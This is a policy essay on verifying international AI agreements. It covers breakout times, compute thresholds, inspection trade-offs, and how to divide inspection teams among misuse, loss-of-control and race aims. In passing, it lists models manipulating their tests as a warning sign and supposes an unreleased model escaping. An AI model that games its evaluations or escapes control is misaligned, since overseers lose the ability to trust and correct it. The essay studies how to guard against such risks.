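A target breakout time also determines how small a secret cluster inspectors must be able to find. If a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ FLOP and governments want the training run alone to take at least a year, inspectors must find any hidden cluster with more than about 3,200 H100s. Satellites can find clusters of about 10,000, so inspectors would need other methods to find smaller ones. If the FLOP needed falls threefold a year, then after two years they would have to find every cluster with more than about 350 H100s.

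If a state withdraws openly, the target looks out of reach unless other states can quickly shut down its chips. A country with 2 million H100-equivalents would take three years to train a model only if the run needed about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If the run needed less, the warning would have to come mostly from the research the state must do before it knows what to train.

Research is the part of a breakout that a state can most easily do in advance. A small team could develop better methods in secret, using little compute, while the country obeyed every limit on training. When the breakout began, only the training run would remain. Under Plan A, the state might not even need secrecy, because researchers have to publish new algorithms, including those too dangerous for anyone to use. A state could prepare to use the forbidden ones on the day it left. One participant in the AI Futures Project's online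 discussion thinks that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, published methods would help a state that seized its large declared clusters much more than one with a small hidden site.

The greatest uncertainty is how much compute a dangerous model needs, because estimates differ by many powers of ten. Estimates of how much uranium a bomb needs differ only modestly. JINSA uses 20 kilograms where the IAEA uses 25, and the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* notes that a design with more explosives needs somewhat less.

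| FLOP needed for a dangerous model | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 28 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 12 days |
| 10²⁶ | 116 days |
| 10²⁷ | 3.2 years |

The essay is right that governments should include a margin for error. Aiming for a breakout time of three years to get at least one allows the estimate to be wrong by a factor of three. But an error of one row in this table is a factor of ten, and a single year of improvement in methods at the usual rate would use up the whole margin.

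No single breakout time could describe an agreement with several aims. A design might give ten months' warning of a rival's lead, ten days' warning of a dangerous training run and none of a stolen model. An average of the three would be meaningless, and publishing only the longest would make the agreement look safer than it is. Governments could be tempted to do that, as the 2015 debate over the Iran nuclear deal shows. A former White House official quoted by FPRI said that the Obama administration needed a one-year figure to sell the deal to Congress and American allies.

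Each government would do better to calculate a separate breakout time for each aim and write down its assumptions: how many chips could be hidden, how much compute a dangerous model needs, which model weights a cheat could start from, and how long a response would take. The governments could then practise the response together. If the exercise showed that they needed three weeks to agree to cut off a data centre's power, an agreement with a four-day breakout time would fail the test, and they would have to decide faster or keep fewer chips ready for training.

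## When one agreement must serve conflicting aims

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) distinguishes three aims an arms-control treaty can have: disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival. Scholars argue about which aim is right, but policymakers have usually pursued more than one at a time. The Nixon administration combined them when it negotiated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

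An AI agreement will probably have mixed aims too, because misuse, loss of control and racing each worry different people in the same government. This is manageable if each aim just needs its own check, but harder when a measure that reduces one danger increases another.

### The rankings side by side

The table rates each layer's capability relevance for the three aims and marks the best compromise between relevance and observability.

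| Layer | Observability | Misuse | Loss of control | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | High | Low | Low | High |
| Compute stock | High for large sites, low for small ones | Low | Medium | High (best compromise) |
| Compute allocation | Low from outside, medium with access | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Training run | Low from outside, medium with access | Low | High (best compromise) | Medium |
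| Model weights | Low, except for published models | High | High | Low |
| Testing | Medium, if the developer cooperates | Medium (best compromise) | Medium | Medium |
| Deployment | High for public products, low inside companies | High | High inside companies, low for public products | Medium |
| Use | Very low | High | Low | Low |

The relevance ratings and the choices of best compromise are all judgements. Nobody has measured how much a government could learn about a coming epidemic from a list of training runs. The observability ratings for chips and large sites have better support, because analysts have compared satellite estimates with permits and sales records. The observability ratings for training runs and compute allocation depend on tools that are still immature.

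The best compromises are at three different layers, so an agreement with all three aims needs at least three kinds of check. Even the easiest, checking compute, is politically sensitive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that some countries already restrict exports of the hardware.

### Moving compute from research to customers

Moving compute from capability research to customers delays the development of more dangerous models, but lets people use current models more. In Dean and Larsen's example, the shares of compute for customers and for misuse filters both grow to about 2.7 times their former size. If the filters keep missing the same fraction of dangerous requests, about 2.7 times as many of those requests will get through.

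How much this matters depends on the attacker. A terrorist who needs a few hundred answers about a pathogen could buy them before the change, so extra capacity makes little difference. A gang that wants to search a million company networks for flaws needs a lot of compute and would benefit from lower prices.

The best reply is to move the compute only to models that have passed the misuse tests. A delay could also help. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) compares a cap on research compute with a lag, under which companies may do AI research only with models that are some months old. A "uniform" lag would apply to outside users as well as the company's own staff, which would give defenders some time to prepare. Ideally, elifland and romeo would combine the cap with a lag, because the cap works at once and the lag has more lasting benefits.

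The freed compute could also go to safety research, the third destination in Gan's model. Outsiders can't misuse that compute, but companies earn nothing from it directly, so an agreement would probably have to require them to devote a minimum share to safety research.

### Publishing weights or research

Publishing a model's weights spreads its benefits and might reassure a rival that nobody will deny it access, but it also gives misusers the model permanently. Leicht worries that defenders may still be struggling to cope with Anthropic's Mythos when an open-weight model with the same abilities appears. The reassurance is also fairly weak, because a rival mostly fears the models a developer has not released.

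Publishing research should do more to calm a race. Cotra describes on the blog Planned Obsolescence how this would work under Plan A. Anyone could see roughly what an AI researcher sees, including training code, and could run the same experiments, but nobody could copy the weights. If a company broke a rule, its competitors' researchers could notice at once. Cotra works at METR, where evaluators currently have to explain in advance how each fact they want to publish bears on risk. For months during METR's last big assessment, only a tiny group could discuss all the evidence.

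Open research would give away extremely valuable company secrets and much of the American lead, so Cotra expects governments to settle for more limited auditing. Open research would also help anyone with a hidden cluster. Securing the weights stops most terrorists, who couldn't train a large model themselves, but it doesn't stop a state.

One option is for the two governments to show dangerous research only to each other's inspectors and publish the rest, since the public doesn't need to see the dangerous work for a rival government to be reassured. Restricting access this way would protect against terrorists, but each government would have to trust its main rival with the most dangerous methods.

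### Gathering chips in a few places

Suppose a country has 2 million H100-equivalents spread evenly over 200 sites, and inspectors visit every site once a month. Gathering the chips in 20 sites would reduce the number of monthly visits from 200 to 20, but an enemy that destroyed five sites would then eliminate 25% of the chips instead of 2.5%.

This vulnerability is partly an advantage for preventing loss of control, because other states can stop a forbidden training run. But it is dangerous in a race, because a government that expects to lose its chips has a reason to act first.

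A military planner can learn little from a register of large sites beyond what satellite images show. Inspectors could reveal more, such as which power line a site cannot run without, so the agreement should keep such details out of their reports. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military installations. They want to reduce what inspectors see by accident, but separation would also make an attack on AI chips less likely to hit an army base or a hospital's records.

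Governments don't have to choose the smallest possible number of sites, either. With 50 sites, inspectors would already avoid three quarters of the visits, and if the country lost five sites, it would lose 10% of its chips.

### Freezing training but keeping the chips

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States has a large enough advantage over China to slow down. Parrack sees that advantage as having about nine times as much AI compute, which matters more than a few months' lead in research. As AI improves, a country with more compute can run more AI researchers, as well as more AI workers for the economy and, if needed, the military.

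A Chinese official could see the same argument as a reason to refuse. During a freeze on training, American chips could run nine times as many AI workers as Chinese chips. If the freeze collapsed and both countries used the same share of their chips, a training run that took the United States four days would take China 36.

The best reply is to limit the chips as well as how they are used. A cap on new chips stops the breakout time from shrinking further, and slow links between existing chips lengthen it a little. Neither changes the nine-to-one ratio. China would want a smaller ratio, but in Parrack's analysis the American lead in compute makes a slowdown feasible. Better instruments can't resolve this conflict, so the two governments would have to bargain over it.

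### Inspecting training runs and weights

A Chinese inspector who checks an American training run for signs of danger could learn a better training method and take it back to China. The inspection would reduce the risk of losing control of that model, but the United States might refuse it for fear of losing the race.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes a trade-off between transparency and security. In its model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. The monitor must see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that it would gain by attacking or by starting an arms race of its own. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the monitored state can safely allow, the two states cannot reach a deal, even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

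Leaving out a small discount for delay, cheating does not pay if:

(p + d × (1 − p)) × R ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a month of secret work succeeds, and d is the chance that the monitor detects work that has not yet succeeded. R is the reward for compliance, which a cheating party loses if it is caught or if its success becomes obvious. G is the gain from success and k is the cost of the work. With invented values of 8 for R, 40 for G and 0.5 for k, the monitor needs a detection chance of at least 14% a month if p is 5%, and 38% if p is 10%. Better algorithms that speed up secret work raise p, so they can force the parties to accept more intrusive monitoring.

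Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because cheating on a ban changes the balance of power more. A few thousand hidden chips hardly change who is ahead in an AI race, so limiting a race is more like the limit of a hundred. But one hidden training run could be enough to cause loss of control, so preventing that is more like the ban and probably requires more intrusive inspections.

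The naval treaties between the world wars needed no inspections, because countries could track large warships through spies and newspapers. Aircraft were harder to monitor, since a factory could switch from civilian to military production. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain feared they would reveal how low its military stocks were, and that France would then stop believing British promises to defend it. The great powers never agreed to limit aircraft.

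A government can badly misread a refusal to admit inspectors, as the United States did with Iraq. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that had hidden the weapons. That office also protected Saddam, and the United States was helping his opponents. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. An AI company or government that turns inspectors away may be hiding a violation, or it may only be protecting other secrets.

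The Soviet-American treaty on intermediate-range missiles, signed in 1987, shows how states can ease the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. The two sides later agreed on less access and a sensor at a missile factory, which showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors also used a neutron detector to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside.

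According to the same paper, AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes before they happen. That is true of a model's dangerous abilities, but monitoring network traffic and recomputing answers might eventually provide a similar check on narrower claims, such as "these chips run only approved models".

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why states find it hard to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones. Daley draws on the paper's comparison of missile silos, which are easy to distinguish from civilian buildings, with fermenters, which may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large AI cluster is as visible as a silo, but as with a fermenter, it can be hard to tell what it is being used for.

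### Daley's feedback loop

Daley works through a deliberately demanding case in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on chips covered by their agreement. The agreement forbids a larger run unless its owner has declared it and inspectors monitor it. National law requires AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat receives narrow extracts from these records, compares them with chip inventories, and asks for a supervised visit if something looks wrong. The two governments agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one.

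The agreement would only give each side warning of what the other is doing, without capping anyone's capabilities. A real version would also need the cooperation of other countries that host the chips. Daley uses the case to give three warnings from the history of arms control.

The first warning is based on Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. To check whether a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how fast a state can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do national-security work.

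Daley also warns that AI makes monitors better spies. A series of harmless-looking totals might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if an analyst combines them with satellite images and job advertisements. A rival can also store the data and study them later with better AI, so the inspected state has to consider what future systems might infer.

Daley's third warning draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which politics, rather than the capability of the instruments, determined how much monitoring counted as adequate. A state could weaken the seismic signal of a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. A compute threshold is open to the same kind of argument over how large a secret training run inspectors must be able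 to find, and how quickly.

These three problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts the data it provides. Its rival then becomes less sure that the government is complying, and the agreement's opponents in the rival country use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

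Daley thinks governments can slow this loop but not break it. Daley's main proposal is "filterability", which means separating the answer about compliance from everything else an inspector might learn. The inspected state could check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six limited verification tasks, but not across a whole agreement or against a hostile state.

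Daley also wants experts to test suspected ways of cheating under assumptions that both sides accept in advance, so that opponents can't present every imaginable trick as fatal. This joint testing should begin before negotiating positions become fixed. Scientists took two decades to prepare the monitoring for the nuclear test ban, which Daley thinks is too long for AI.

The loop is an inference from history, and nobody has measured how strong it would be for AI. The missile treaty suggests it can also run in reverse, since both sides settled for less access and gained an agreement. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* summarises a 2026 book by Vaynman, which argues that domestic uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

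The loop should be weakest for chip counts, which reveal little about what the chips compute, and strongest for training inspections, where the evidence is closest to the secrets. Preventing loss of control is therefore the aim most exposed to the loop.

### When a warning is enough

A warning is enough if the government that receives it can still prevent the harm or protect itself. In a race, that government might speed up its own work. Daley thinks an exchange of warnings is most plausible when both countries expect to go on developing AI and neither expects a small, temporary lead to become permanent. The harm from an emergency race must also outweigh the benefit of secrecy. If a large lead would be decisive, the leading country has little reason to join.

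A warning halfway through a training run helps prevent loss of control only if someone has the power to stop the run. A warning that model weights have been stolen comes too late to prevent misuse. Daley says a system provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, suggests that governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing much more of the research, models manipulating their tests, or an unusual rise in chip use. If these showed that danger was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would automatically have to slow or pause specified work. Verification would not have to be perfect, as long as cheating was risky and costly enough to make compliance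 the better choice.

NIPP (2026), in a sceptical paper on arms control, doubts that governments act on the violations they detect. It argues that Washington avoids confronting violators to protect the negotiating process, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. This is a serious problem for an agreement that offers only warnings, because warnings are useful only if governments act on them. A commitment to slow or stop AI development after a warning would help somewhat, since a government that did nothing would be openly breaking its own promise.

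### Ways to settle the conflicts

Governments could rank the aims and follow the higher-ranked one when two conflict. If preventing misuse comes first, they would restrict the publication of dangerous weights even if this made a rival more nervous. If preventing loss of control comes first, they would accept that inspections may leak some secrets. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* quotes one aim from around the time of the Trump-Xi summit, to make sure "nonstate actors don't get ahold of these models", which would put preventing misuse first. A ranking is useful mainly when negotiators write it down, because each government may otherwise assume that the other shares its own.

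Separate agreements would let countries agree on the easier subjects first. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), the major powers are beginning to agree on the most catastrophic risks while competing over chips and standards. They could sign a narrow agreement on biological misuse without settling how many chips each may own.

The naval treaties show a weakness of this approach, since spending on large warships fell while other kinds of military buildup continued. The agreements would also not be fully independent. Lifland thinks nearly all pacing proposals need checks on both how much compute exists and how companies use it. Several agreements could share one chip register, but an error in it would weaken them all.

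Duties could also start at different times. Lifland and colleagues propose a sequence for American companies that might later suit an international agreement. The simplest step is a temporary pause, which could mean requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. The next step could require them to use at least 70% for customers and at least 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish the code and outputs of that research, with few exceptions, so auditors would not need to decide whether it was about safety. An alternative is to allow AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The last step is a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, which outside experts would assess.

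This sequence starts with the rules that are easiest to check, but the first rule is also among the most restrictive. It sends every chip to customers, so misuse tests and filters must be ready before it takes effect. Rival governments may find it easier to start with declarations and warnings and add limits later, but that order offers less protection if danger comes early.

The remaining approach is to limit what inspectors learn. Amodo wants the parties to define a few narrow claims that outsiders can check without seeing weights, training or customer data, test questions or unrelated details of the site. In China, Dong similarly points to cryptography that can prove something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

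Another option is a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state complies. Coe and Vaynman warn that both sides must trust it to be impartial and to keep out spies. The CIA, for example, reportedly penetrated the UN inspections in Iraq.

Limiting what inspectors learn should come first, because it reduces the drawbacks of inspections for every aim. It doesn't help with the ratio of chips or the publication of weights, where governments still have to decide which aim matters more.

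### Dividing a fixed inspection budget

Governments will also have to rank their aims when they divide up money and staff. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to verify such restrictions and ranks them within groups, such as finding secret projects or checking declared chips, by informally weighing costs and benefits. A government with a limited budget would also have to compare the groups with each other. The numbers in the following example are invented.

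Two states pay for six inspection teams, which can count chips, monitor training runs or test deployed models. For each task, one team finds half the violations and every further team finds half of those that remain, so two teams find 75% and three find 87.5%. The scores out of 10 show how much a perfect check would help with each aim.

| Check | Misuse | Loss of control | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
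| Chip counts | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Run monitoring | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Deployment tests | 8 | 2 | 1 |

If the states care most about preventing a race, they might give that aim 60% of the weight, loss of control 30% and misuse 10%. Chip counts score 8 for the race, 2 for loss of control and 0 for misuse, so their weighted value is 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4. The first team assigned to chip counts adds half of this, or 2.7, the second adds 1.35, and each further team adds half as much as the one before. The states send each team to the task where it adds most. If they care most about misuse, they give misuse 60% and the race 10%.

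| | Chip counts | Run monitoring | Deployment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the race comes first | 5.4 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Teams if the race comes first | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Value if misuse comes first | 1.4 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Teams if misuse comes first | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Monitoring of runs gets two teams under either ranking, because loss of control has the same weight in both. If the states divide the teams to prevent a race when preventing misuse matters more, they get 19% less value than they could have. They get 14% less if they make the opposite mistake.

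States that disagree about the ranking could assign two teams to each task, and each state would lose less than 5% by its own measure. The loss is small because the first teams assigned to a task find most of the violations. If each team instead found a fixed sixth of all the violations, each state would want all six teams on the task it ranks first. With two teams on each task, the state that puts preventing a race first would then lose 24%, and the state that puts preventing misuse first would lose 38%.

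The example so far ignores that inspectors can monitor runs only on chips they know about. Suppose that one chip-counting team finds half the chips, two find 75%, and so on, and that run monitoring covers only the chips they find. The best division of teams for preventing a race stays the same. If preventing misuse is the priority, the states should move one team from run monitoring to chip counts, leaving two on chips, one on runs and three on deployment tests.

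Equipment may be scarce as well as staff. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that if only a few chips with built-in verification are available, governments could use them to test the finished model instead of verifying its whole training run. That suits states that put misuse first, but a test of the finished model may come too late to prevent loss of control.

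Some signs would suggest that the states had ranked their aims wrongly. If they put preventing a race first but misuse is the greater danger, chip declarations will keep matching inspectors' counts while reports of misuse increase. If they put preventing misuse first but racing is the greater danger, models will pass their tests while power use grows beyond what the declared chips can explain, or while one government relaxes its safety rules and cites the other's data centres as the reason. An escape by an unreleased model would suggest that the states had given loss of control too little weight under either ranking.

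An absence of violations is harder to interpret, because the inspections may be deterring them. The states could test this by moving one inspection team to a different task for a few months. If the team found more serious violations in its new task, and violations did not increase in the area it left, the states should make the move permanent.
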